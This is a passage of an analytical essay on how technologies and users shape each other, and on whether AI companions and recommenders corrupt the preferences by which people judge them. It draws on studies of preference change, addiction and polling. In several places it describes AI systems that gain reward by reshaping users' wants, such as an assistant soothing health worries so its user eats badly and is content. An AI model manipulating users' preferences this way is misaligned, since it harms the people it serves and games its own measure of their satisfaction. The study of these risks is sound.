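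In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993), Winner accused social constructivists of "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". He complained that they explain why one design beat another but seldom study how the winning design affects communities, everyday life or people's sense of self. If it changes people's sense of self, the groups that shaped the technology are not quite the same groups afterwards.

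Winner also objected that SCOT defines groups too narrowly and leaves out those it treats as irrelevant. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* describes the usual test, under which a group counts if it explicitly gives the technology a meaning. Women cyclists and anti-cyclists pass this test, but people who had no say, or whom nobody thought to ask, may have left no record of what the technology meant to them.

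Kline and Pinch reply that historians can look for groups they would expect to be excluded, such as women or African Americans. That is a fair answer when historians can name the missing group. But the missing preferences may also be ones that current users held ten years earlier. If a bakery's customers all come to like sweeter bread, nobody still prefers the old loaf, and a historian using SCOT would record a satisfied group and a settled design.

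A technology can also affect whether people think they have a choice. Dotson (2015) argues that constraints in people's surroundings shape their experiences and habits of thought, and so help produce citizens' technocratic beliefs. Someone who has always depended on a car may find it hard to imagine a town planned around anything else, and so might never think of using their legal power to change it.

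### Designers who invent their users

The three steps look circular partly because they leave out time. A technology in one decade can form interests that shape its successor in the next, so no technology has to create the interests that shape it. Social shaping therefore still works as an explanation, but this does not ensure that the process leads to outcomes people would have wanted.

Some accounts of social shaping never assumed independent users. *Configuring the user* (1991) draws on the eighteen months that the sociologist Steve Woolgar spent inside a company that made microcomputers, mostly for schools. He concluded that designing the computer also meant configuring its user, or defining, enabling and constraining what the user could do. Staff traded stories about what "the user" was like, and departments accused each other of not knowing. Some engineers saw little point in asking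 users what they wanted, since users knew only about what was already available.

The company wanted to keep the new computer secret, so it didn't test it on outsiders. The six test subjects included two night-shift workers, a technical writer, the head of the department running the tests, and Woolgar. The testers asked a woman named Ruth to connect a printer. She couldn't see where the plug went and decided that she "must be extremely thick". The testers eventually realised they had given her a lead for an older range of computers, which made the task impossible.

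Ruth assumed the equipment was right and she was wrong until people who knew more about it corrected her. The company had largely invented the "user" who influenced this computer. But the company's departments had many interests of their own and argued about them, so social forces shaped the machine with little influence from users' independent preferences. Cowan's refrigerators are a similar case, since the companies' resources mostly determined the outcome.

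As an explanation of why technologies turn out as they do, then, social shaping does not presuppose that their users have independent preferences. But it also does not imply that the public is in charge, because a feed that an operator designed to change its users' tastes would be as socially shaped as the bicycle.

Woolgar accepts that configuring also has limits. Users may always find uses that nobody invited, even if the company then treats those uses as bizarre. *Reconfiguring the user* goes further and argues that users and their own organisations also configure designers, and that the boundary between user and designer is fluid.

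### Co-production and moral judgement

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, gives a more general account in *States of Knowledge* (2004). She uses "co-production" to mean that people's ways of knowing the world and their ways of living in it form together. For example, when a city starts measuring air pollution street by street, its residents have something new to demand, and their demands then affect where the city puts the next monitors. The demand has no pure form that existed before any measurement. Disch reasons similarly about representatives and the people they represent.

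The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek applies this kind of thinking to morality in *Moralizing Technology* (2011). His best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. A scan presents the foetus as a patient in its own right and may reveal a serious condition, which means the parents have to decide what to do. Declining the scan becomes a decision too. So the technology affects both the moral question the parents face and the information they use to answer it, which Verbeek calls mediation.

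Verbeek does not think ultrasound's influence makes the parents unfree. Drawing on Michel Foucault, he treats freedom as the ability to take a position on the influences that form us, since nobody escapes all influence. This seems right about ultrasound. The scan makes parents face a decision, but parents who see the same kind of scan decide differently because they also bring their religion, their finances and their experience of disability.

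That variety is useful evidence. If people who have used the same technology for years still disagree about it, something besides the technology must be contributing to their judgement. Agreement is harder to interpret, because people could all like a technology because it shaped what they want or because it is good.

### Cars on American farms

American farmers judged the early car harshly, by standards that the car had not shaped. They called it the "devil wagon". Cars frightened horses, killed chickens and belonged to rich people from the city. Kline and Pinch report that some counties in West Virginia and Pennsylvania banned cars. In 1909, farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped thirteen cars.

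Manufacturers responded with cheaper cars that could cope with country roads, most successfully the Ford Model T of 1908. By 1920, 30% of farm households owned a car, compared with 24% of other households. Farmers also used cars in ways the makers had not planned. They jacked up the back, ran a belt from a wheel, and used the engine to shell corn, saw wood or pump water. In 1906, six of the seven manufacturers that answered a farm paper's survey firmly opposed the practice, mainly because it could damage the engine or the gears.

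Other companies started to sell kits for turning a car into a tractor, and Kline and Pinch counted 22 such companies. Ford had publicised farmers' inventive uses of its cars for years, but it turned against conversions once it was preparing its own trucks and tractors. In 1916 it told dealers they would lose their dealerships if they altered cars in ways it had not approved. By the early 1950s farmers had stopped using their cars for such work and were buying tractors and pickup trucks instead. Manufacturers had developed these partly in response to what farmers had been doing with their cars.

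The car and its users changed each other. Many farm men took pride in being good with machinery, which gave them the confidence to adapt the car. Adapting it then strengthened the idea that machinery was men's work. Kline and Pinch found only one woman who had adapted a car herself, a farmer who used hers to pull a hay rake in 1918. They offer the case to correct their own approach, which had included too little about power and about how technologies change the groups that shape them.

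The farmers' complaints ended in different ways. The complaint that cars were expensive and useless on country roads faded largely because manufacturers changed the car. Critics had also warned that cars would ruin the local school, church and general store. According to Kline and Pinch, that complaint died out because "the countryside was transformed in the very manner feared by the critics". People drove to larger towns, and the old institutions lost their place in rural life.

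Kline and Pinch tell this story to show what users can do, and the part about the first complaint does show it. The second complaint looks more like an example of Winner's point. Later generations may have been right to prefer the bigger school, but their contentment is poor evidence that the critics were wrong, because the critics had predicted the change and objected to it beforehand.

### Standards from somewhere else

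The farm men who put their cars to work did not need preferences independent of all technology. Many had already run steam engines and stationary petrol engines, which had formed their skills and some of their wants. But they wanted power for jobs that existed before the car, and it mattered that neither the car nor the companies selling it had formed those wants.

This suggests that people can correct a technology without having independent preferences, as long as they can judge it by something it does not control, such as experience of other things, the opinions of rival groups, the lives of people who do not use it, or memories of life before it. For example, if sporting young men had been the only bicycle riders, makers would have had little reason to lower the wheels. The pressure to do so came from people who wanted transport but were put off by the high-wheeler. Victorian ideas about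 women did much to shape their preferences, but the high-wheeler did not.

People who do not use a technology can matter even after it has become established. Before the Second World War, the US government promoted electricity on farms. Kline (2002), in *Resisting Development, Reinventing Modernity*, found that many farm men and women opposed it or bought fewer appliances than its promoters wanted. People can also give up a technology after years of use. According to *Technology's Retreat* (1987), a million fewer American farms had telephones in 1940 than in 1920, and at least a third of the farm homes that once had one lost it. This does not show as clearly that people judged the telephone unsatisfactory, since some may have been unable to pay for it during the Depression.

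People also need the power to act on an outside standard. In 1915, a US government survey was still recording complaints from farm women that speeding cars made it dangerous to drive their horse-drawn buggies. The women knew what was wrong, but buggies disappeared from the roads anyway.

A more serious objection is that the requirement is too easy to meet. Everyone has some experience that a given technology did not supply, so a critic could never show that people had lost the ability to judge it. This objection can be answered by asking how relevant that experience is to judging the technology. A teenager whose first close confidant is an AI has much less to compare it with than a man with thirty years of human friendships, even if she has plenty of experience in other areas.

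AI may also affect how people learn from these outside sources, in a way that a farmer's car could not. An assistant can summarise other people's complaints about AI and describe what life was like before it. If people usually learned about both by asking an assistant, the sources would still exist, but people would mostly encounter them through the technology they were supposed to judge.

### When influence runs mostly one way

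Even if people and technology always form each other, as co-production holds, they can do so very unequally, so there can still be grounds to object to AI shaping what people want. Co-production does imply that there was no untouched public for AI to corrupt, and Kulveit and colleagues make a similar concession about culture in a footnote. A small change to the invented feed shows how unequal the influence can be.

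Remove the operator's target and the friends who pull users back. Suppose the technology starts at 60 on the scale and users' wants start at 0. Each year the technology moves a fraction a of the remaining distance towards users, and users move a fraction b of it towards the technology. They eventually meet at

$$\text{meeting point} = 60 \times \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Suppose users start at 0 on a scale and the technology starts at 60. If the technology closes 30% of the remaining gap each year and users close 10%, they meet at 15, and the technology has done three quarters of the moving. If those speeds are reversed, they meet at 45, and users have done three quarters of it. In both cases, each has shaped the other and users end up completely satisfied. Co-production is therefore compatible with the claim that influence has become one-sided, but supporting that claim requires knowing where both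 started.

Real designs and desires can't be placed on a single scale, and there is often no record of where they started. But for each complaint, such as the farmers' two complaints about the car, a historian can ask whether it ended because the technology changed or because the people did. Answering that takes more than a single survey. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams, revisiting Woolgar's study, argue that research on technology should link a series of studies instead of relying on snapshots. A measure of one-sidedness would also need a linked series.

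Users influenced by a technology also add to its influence on others. *User-made Immobilities* (Kanger and Schot, 2016) describes the users of American cars as legitimators and citizens as well as consumers. People who had taken to driving could make it seem normal to others and press governments for roads. If a technology first appeals to a well-connected minority, those users could therefore build wider support for it without its maker doing anything further.

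How much people's preferences matter also depends on the scale we look at. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in a 2015 article on technological determinism that determinist and constructivist accounts can each be right under different conditions. A close look at a few years of a technology's history shows many choices that could have gone differently. Over long periods and across whole societies, economic and military competition narrows the options, because groups that refuse a technology that makes their rivals richer or stronger tend to fall behind.

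Farmers could decide whether a car also ran the corn sheller, but a county was much less likely to be able to keep cars out for good while its neighbours used them to get crops to market. On Dafoe's account, the public would have more say over AI companions, which a country could restrict without doing much harm to its army or economy, than over AI that runs factories or designs weapons. People might adopt AI for factories and weapons while disliking it the whole time. Their standards would not have changed, but they would lack the power to act on them.

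## Which changes of preference spoil the feedback?

People acquire nearly all their preferences through some outside influence, so anyone who argues that AI breaks the feedback needs a way to tell distortion from ordinary learning. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests, but each gives the wrong answer in at least one case.

Suppose Nadia rates two ways of spending an evening, once before trying an AI companion and again after a year with one. The numbers are invented.

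| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Evening with friends | 10 | 3 |
| Evening with the companion | 4 | 8 |

At the start of the year she prefers her friends to the companion by 6 points, but by the end she prefers the companion by 5. If her country held a vote on restricting companions, she might vote for the restriction at the start and against it at the end.

Neither ranking is neutral. The earlier Nadia had never tried a companion, and her friends had helped form her taste for their company. The later Nadia knows both kinds of company, but the companion helped form her ranking, and its maker earns money from the result.

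Combining the two rankings does not settle the matter either, because somebody has to choose how much weight each Nadia gets, and here that choice decides the answer. Let w be the weight on the later Nadia's ratings and 1 − w the weight on the earlier Nadia's. Friends rank higher if 6(1 − w) is more than 5w, that is, if w is below about 0.55. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal for a weighted sum of this kind over a person's past, present and future selves. The sum also works only if a 10 means the same thing to both Nadias.

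### How the change came about

One possible test is whether the influence bypassed Nadia's reasoning. Franklin and colleagues report an argument by Colburn that subliminal methods interfere with people's autonomy, because people cannot understand why they have the resulting preferences. But people learn to like olives by eating them, with very little reasoning. An influence can also work through reasoning and still distort, as when an assistant gives twenty true arguments for one side and none for the other. And people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works, according to Ashton and Franklin (2022) in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*.

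The philosopher John Christman assesses a desire by how the person would react to its history. Mele (2020) quotes his conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she paid attention to its development and did not resist, or would not have resisted had she paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. Suppose Nadia learns that the company tested hundreds of greetings and kept the ones that brought people back. If she would have resisted had she known, her new preference fails the test.

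But a pianist who fought every lesson as a child would arguably fail it too, however much she now loves music. And some people who pass perhaps should not. A review of Christman's later book, *The Politics of Persons*, discusses a soldier's code of honour that demands unconditional obedience. On Christman's account, a soldier who affirms the code after sustained reflection can still be autonomous, but his approval of his commanders would be very weak evidence that they were any good. Nadia has a milder version of this problem, since she now reflects on the companion with values it helped to form.

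The social theorist Jon Elster was concerned with people who adapt to a bad situation. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster's "adaptive preferences" form in the same way, when people stop wanting what they cannot have without realising it. The residents who lost interest in evening buses after the council cancelled them fit this description. So does a footballer who drifts into coaching after an injury and comes to love it, though few people would call his new preference a distortion. The description also fails to cover Nadia's case, at least at first, because the companion gave her an extra option and her friends were still there.

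### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn the conflict between earlier and later selves into mathematics. An ordinary Markov decision process, the framework described earlier for recommenders, has one fixed reward function. They add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she judges outcomes, including her beliefs and emotions. The transition function becomes

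$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so that an action can change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. To add up the rewards over a period, someone must now decide which θ judges each step. If no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous. Nadia's case is one example. They compare eight ways of choosing.

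| Preferences that judge each step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those she has at that moment | It pays to turn her into someone easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those she had at the start | She may be stuck with them, or suffer for an old ambition |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
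| Her current ones, with any departure from that natural course forbidden | Often the system may do nothing |
| Her current ones, looking only one step ahead | Quick influence still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One set chosen in advance as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set she could have, none of which may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often the system may do nothing |

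Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to the first rule, because they value each click by the user's taste at the time. A system following this rule would leave Nadia with her friends, because evenings with them score 10 and evenings with the companion score 8. But if her later rating of the companion were 11, a system that planned far enough ahead would gain by changing her, as in the earlier example of the feed and celebrity gossip. Carroll and colleagues prove that such a system always gains by changing a person who has two possible sets of preferences, cannot change back, and gets more satisfaction on average in the long run once changed.

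Shortening a system's planning horizon does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets the next click but damages the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes for the short term is more likely to promote it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

People often understand their lives better afterwards, which makes the later self's verdict an appealing test, but the influence may have produced that verdict. In one of the paper's examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well, so she ends up eating badly and is truly content.

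Judging a change by the person's earlier preferences can be just as bad. A therapy chatbot that followed a user's starting preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise soon have questioned. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that served that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

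Tomašev and colleagues model what could happen if a whole society's assistants held on to old preferences. In their model, people's values move towards whatever suits present conditions and also towards the assistant's picture of them, which is always slightly out of date. Suppose conditions shift by v each year, people close a fraction w of the gap to them, the assistant pulls people a fraction α of the way back towards its picture, and the picture catches up with people by a fraction λ. If friends all move together, the equations imply that people's values eventually trail behind conditions by

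$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With v = 1 and w = 0.1, the lag is 10 without an assistant. Adding an assistant with α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1 raises it to 40, even though the assistant has no aims of its own and only serves an outdated version of its user. If the assistant updates its picture of the user faster, at λ = 0.6, the lag is 15. This gives a mechanism for Wihbey's worry that AI could hold people to preferences they would have outgrown. The model assumes that some set of values is best for each society at each moment, which is a large part of what people disagree about.

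Carroll and colleagues' last rule avoids choosing between selves. The system may influence someone only if every self she could become would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the system doing nothing. The rule forbids drawing Nadia away from her friends, because the earlier Nadia objects. It might allow reminding her of her friends' birthdays, if both the earlier and later Nadia would rate their evenings together a little higher as a result. But where the possible selves disagree sharply, the rule lets the system do very little, and it would rule out a good deal of therapy and education.

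All of this assumes that the system has perfect information about people's preferences and how they change. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even then. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe both an influence that seems sinister and one that seems welcome. Suppose Nadia had joined a choir and her four ratings had changed in the same way. Few people would worry, so the reason to worry about the companion must lie outside the ratings.

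### Influence compared with what?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to limit influence without banning it. They start with a baseline, such as giving the user no recommendations. At each time t, Δₜ is the distance between the preferences the system is expected to produce and those the baseline would have produced. The system must then satisfy

$$\Delta_t \leq \delta \ \text{ at every } t, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \leq B$$

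where B is a total budget for influence. Nadia's preference for friends over the companion went from +6 to −5, a shift of 11 points. If the baseline is a life without the companion, in which she would have stayed at +6, then δ = 2 would have kept her at +4 or above.

Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, though as written it limits how far a person can be from the baseline at any moment. Lasting changes also use up more of the budget than brief ones, so a good teacher could exhaust it well before a propagandist did. Measured monthly, a one-point shift that lasts two years uses up 24 points, while a five-point shift that lasts only for the month before an election uses up 5.

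The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose a regulator compared Nadia's companion with rival apps, and the typical rival would have moved her to −4. The regulator would then count her companion as moving her 1 point instead of 11. If every company shifted its users equally far, none would appear to have any influence.

A baseline of no intervention avoids that, but Kanwal and Tran concede that it fails when a person's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. By that baseline, a programme that helps a heavy drinker to stop counts as a large influence, because he would otherwise have kept drinking. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline. The definition of "safe shifts" for recommenders used a random feed, and the month-long companion trial compared warm models with cold ones. Once most people have companions, life without one will also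 be harder to observe, because the few who still refuse will probably differ from everyone else.

### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin argue that no baseline can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because some people want their preferences to change. One of the two dislikes mushrooms, wishes he liked them, and would be grateful if a recommender gave him the taste. They therefore want systems to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to acquire them. For example, someone can enjoy a film and wish she didn't.

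They suggest that if a recommender could predict how an item would change its user, it could ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. If asked at the start, Nadia might have said that she did not want to care less about her friends, in which case the companion changed her against her wishes. A shy man who wanted to feel more at ease in conversation might have agreed to that change.

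But meta-preferences can themselves come from a bad source. A woman whose family taught her that ambition is unbecoming may love her job and wish she didn't. Losing her ambition would give her the preferences she wants, but it is hard to call that an improvement. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then change their other preferences freely. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable, since a new burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, but nobody knows how much protection this gives.

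Asking what people would want with full information, no pressure and time to think does not solve the problem. Franklin and colleagues observe that relying on the preferences people would have under those conditions is itself a meta-preference, and some people feel their truest preferences emerge in emotional moments.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short written answers in which people from 75 countries described how an AI model should behave. People rejected influence on users in 265 answers (18%), more often than they rejected any other trait in the study, and wanted it in 12. Some wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human", and others worried about political or commercial bias.

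The question did not mention influence, so people who said nothing about it may not accept it. The 18% also includes complaints about biased answers, which concern beliefs at least as much as preferences. A few people asked for influence without calling it that, such as an AI that encourages users to care about others. The lopsided count is decent evidence that people who think of AI influence unprompted mostly dislike it, but it does not show which changes they would refuse.

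### Using more than planned

Economists have measured one gap between what people do and what they endorse. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines digital addiction as a combination of habit formation, where use today raises demand tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. For the study, about 2,000 American adults installed an app in 2020 that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

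To test for habits, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Participants had predicted this lasting effect quite well, yet they mostly behaved as if their current use would not affect their future use.

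Allcott and colleagues tested for self-control problems by letting some participants set daily limits that they usually could not override on the spot. The limits were optional, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks, and people would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. Using an economic model, the researchers estimated that without self-control problems, people would use these apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. This estimate is larger than 22 minutes because each day's overuse also strengthens the habit.

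On these figures, a company would considerably overestimate how much its users wanted to use its product if it judged by the time they spent on it. The size of the problem varies widely between people. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants had chosen to join the study, early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. Short videos have also become much more popular since then, so today's figure could be quite different.

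People can overuse social media and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of the benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The benefit estimates measure consumer surplus, the value users place on a product beyond what they pay for it, so Galbraith's objection applies if the platforms helped create the wants they satisfy.

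The 31% figure has a similar limitation, because it comes from comparing people's behaviour with the plans they had in 2020, after years of using these apps. Someone whose planned use had grown along with her actual use would have set no limit and shown no gap between the two. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Some had presumably found the right amount, and others may have come to want the amount they used. If the later Nadia's new ratings matched her new plans, she would have no use for a time limit.

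### Approval as evidence

Most of these tests are meant to establish whether a change is good for the person or truly her own. The narrower question for feedback is whether her approval still helps anyone tell a good product from a bad one.

Suppose an AI companion is equally likely to be good or bad by some standard it does not control, such as whether its users still have people to call in an emergency. Suppose also that 80% of users would recommend a good companion and 30% would recommend a bad one (these numbers are invented). A recommendation then raises the chance that the companion is good from 50% to 73%. Now suppose that daily use makes users attached to a companion whether it is good or bad, so the shares who would recommend it rise to 90% for a good one and 80% for a bad one. A recommendation then raises the chance that the companion is good from 50% to only 53%.

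A change of preference therefore spoils feedback to the extent that the product would have caused it regardless of the product's quality. People who try olives often still dislike them, so the approval of those who come to like them is some evidence that olives are good. In the companion trial, warm models increased demand for companionship without reducing loneliness or improving well-being over the month. That result is much closer to the second set of numbers.

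A preference can fail this test without anyone having done wrong. If joining a choir makes nearly everyone love it, however badly it is run, members' praise is poor evidence of how well it is run, even if they understand exactly why they love it. But a dubious influence can leave feedback intact. If a café secretly trains its customers to like jazz, they can still judge its coffee as well as before.

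## Can voters, buyers and regulators still notice and correct the change?

Americans now use AI much more than they did but don't like it any better, so they can evidently still object to it. Turning those objections into correction is harder. People stay on platforms they would rather see disappear, governments act slowly, and most laws that bear on AI's influence were written to stop deception or injury rather than changes in what people want.

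### Correction after release

Narayanan and Kapoor, who made the prediction about persuasion, are fairly confident that society can correct AI as it goes along. In their guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that many steps separate a new AI capability from its effects on society. Companies have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Benefits and harms arrive only when people use the product, so users, employers and legislators have many opportunities to change the result. These steps also take time. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

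They don't claim that anyone can foresee the effects. They say AI companions and the harms of sycophancy surprised most observers, although people had expected some kind of addiction by analogy with social media. They therefore recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They first proposed it mainly for catastrophes but now say it also matters for more diffuse risks, and a slow change in what people want is a very diffuse one.

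One measure they favour is teaching people about AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a very simple version, in which some participants read a general warning before a conversation with a model that tried to change their minds. The warning gave them some protection, whereas warnings about slanted writing suggestions had not helped.

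AI companions don't fit the account of slow adoption well, because a lonely person only has to open an app, while a hospital has to reorganise its work before AI changes how it treats patients. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a delay that no longer exists. In the 1990s people usually used the internet at work or at a friend's house for years before they could afford it at home, but a new AI feature reaches everyone with an account on the same day.

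They also concede that correction has worked poorly for social media. The original essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, says that market forces arguably failed to align revenue with social benefit and that regulators were slow. Competition made things worse in one respect, because TikTok's success pushed rivals to fill their feeds with more recommendations. Their main explanation is that the harm is hard to trace. When a car's brakes fail, everyone can see which company made them, but researchers still disagree about what feeds do to people. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, and AI companions clearly belong with social media.

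Under the definition they borrow from Marchant and Stevens, a resilient society adapts to change in ways that preserve its core values and functions. After a cyberattack on a hospital, everyone agrees that the computers should work again. But if AI has changed the values themselves, people may disagree about what to restore, or see nothing to restore.

### Passing the problem to the state

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society can correct the problems AI causes in another. Suppose AI takes over most paid work, and the state taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and they expect the same to happen with culture. A government that decided which stories and companions were acceptable would gain enormous power over how citizens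 understand the world, and the voters judging it would have been shaped by the culture it approved.

This argument is strong against a law about which values a companion app must express, because such a law gives the government a great deal of influence over people's opinions. It is weak against a law that requires the apps to let people say goodbye without pressuring them to stay, since that gives the government almost no such influence.

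Even a modest law needs a government willing to pass it. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both policy and attitudes to smoking. But tobacco is also an example of correction, although it took half a century. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and little more than a tenth do now, even though the product is addictive and its makers fought back. Opinion turned largely because of evidence about lung cancer, which no advert could alter.

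Kapoor and Narayanan are pessimistic about governments for more ordinary reasons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they explain that resilience requires legislators to pass budgets and agencies to work together, and that the US federal government does both badly after decades of adding procedures and veto points. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

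They still prefer this to having the government decide which models companies may release, partly because they think such restrictions burden toolmakers for crimes that other people commit. That objection is reasonable for terrorists using chatbots, but much weaker for companion apps, because the company itself designs the influence.

### Do people who use AI come to approve of it?

Americans' growing use of AI does not seem to have made them approve of it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though the Pew Research Center changed the question's wording in between. Yet 40% of adults expect AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expect it to be good.

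Americans' views of AI have hardly softened. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30, even though younger adults are much more likely to use chatbots, and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose again to 39%.

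These trends are good evidence against a large effect of use on approval, but they don't rule out a modest one. If a quarter of the new chatbot users had lost their concern, the 16-point rise in use would have lowered national concern by only 4 points. Bad news about jobs could easily have cancelled that out. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71%.

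Comparing users with non-users seems to give more support to the idea that using AI makes people approve of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults in June and July. Heavy users are those who had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month.

| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
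| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| AI will be bad for children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users are three times as likely as non-users to expect a positive impact, but use may not be the cause. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) points out that a survey taken at a single time cannot show whether using AI changes attitudes or people with favorable attitudes choose to use it. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 40 like AI and 60 don't. Thirty of those who like it use it, and so do 15 of those who don't. Two thirds of the users then like AI, compared with 18% of the non-users, even though using it changed nobody's mind.

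Whichever explanation is right, heavy users want regulation almost as much as everyone else. By a rough calculation, the 8-point gap in support between them and non-users could be due to chance in groups of this size, but the 20-point gap in optimism almost certainly isn't. There is no gap on privacy. Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It* also found support for new rules among both regular users and novices, and Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* found that most people with a favourable view of AI still want more regulation.

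One result points the other way. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked whose judgment on AI regulation respondents would trust more. Among all adults, 34% chose their member of Congress and 26% chose the head of an AI company. Among daily AI users, 34% chose their member of Congress and 44% the company head. The difference arose mostly because fewer daily users said they were unsure. The industry's customers may be starting to prefer that it regulate itself, or people who already trust AI companies may be more likely to use their products every day.

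Following the same people over time would help to separate these explanations. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 of its respondents twice, about four months apart, but its published results don't compare people who took up AI between interviews with those who didn't. They do show that opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, so opinion can turn against the industry quickly. As with the cancelled evening buses, residents can see a data centre and know whom to blame.

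These polls can't detect subtler changes in what people want. Their questions are about AI in general, and only 4% of US adults told Pew that they use chatbots for companionship. Someone can dislike the AI industry and still have come to want gossip videos from a feed or companionship from an app. The polls do show that most voters can still disapprove. For now, the 68% who want more regulation seem to be without it more because they lack power than because their standards have changed.

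### Staying on a platform you would abolish

Market feedback can fail even when buyers know what they want. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. If everyone else stayed on the platform, they needed an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

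Both answers make sense, because a student who leaves alone misses the jokes and invitations, but there is less to miss if everybody leaves. An economist who looked only at the first answer would conclude that TikTok was worth $59 a month to each student, even though many of them would rather it did not exist. The students' standards are intact, but they cannot express what they want by leaving on their own. They could do so by voting, because a law applies to everyone at once.

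A companion app should be easier to leave than a social network, since it works just as well if none of the user's friends have it. But leaving could become harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect that as AI takes a larger part in culture and social life, people who avoid it will struggle more to keep up with everyone else.

Competition does not necessarily help either. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) models a platform whose users slowly learn how good its products are. Some products are "glossy", meaning they seem better at first than they are. A platform with data on many earlier users can predict which products will seem glossy. If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform does best by offering good products, and its data benefits users. If the gloss lasts, the platform earns more by steering users to glossy, low-quality products,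 and a larger range gives it more of these to choose from.

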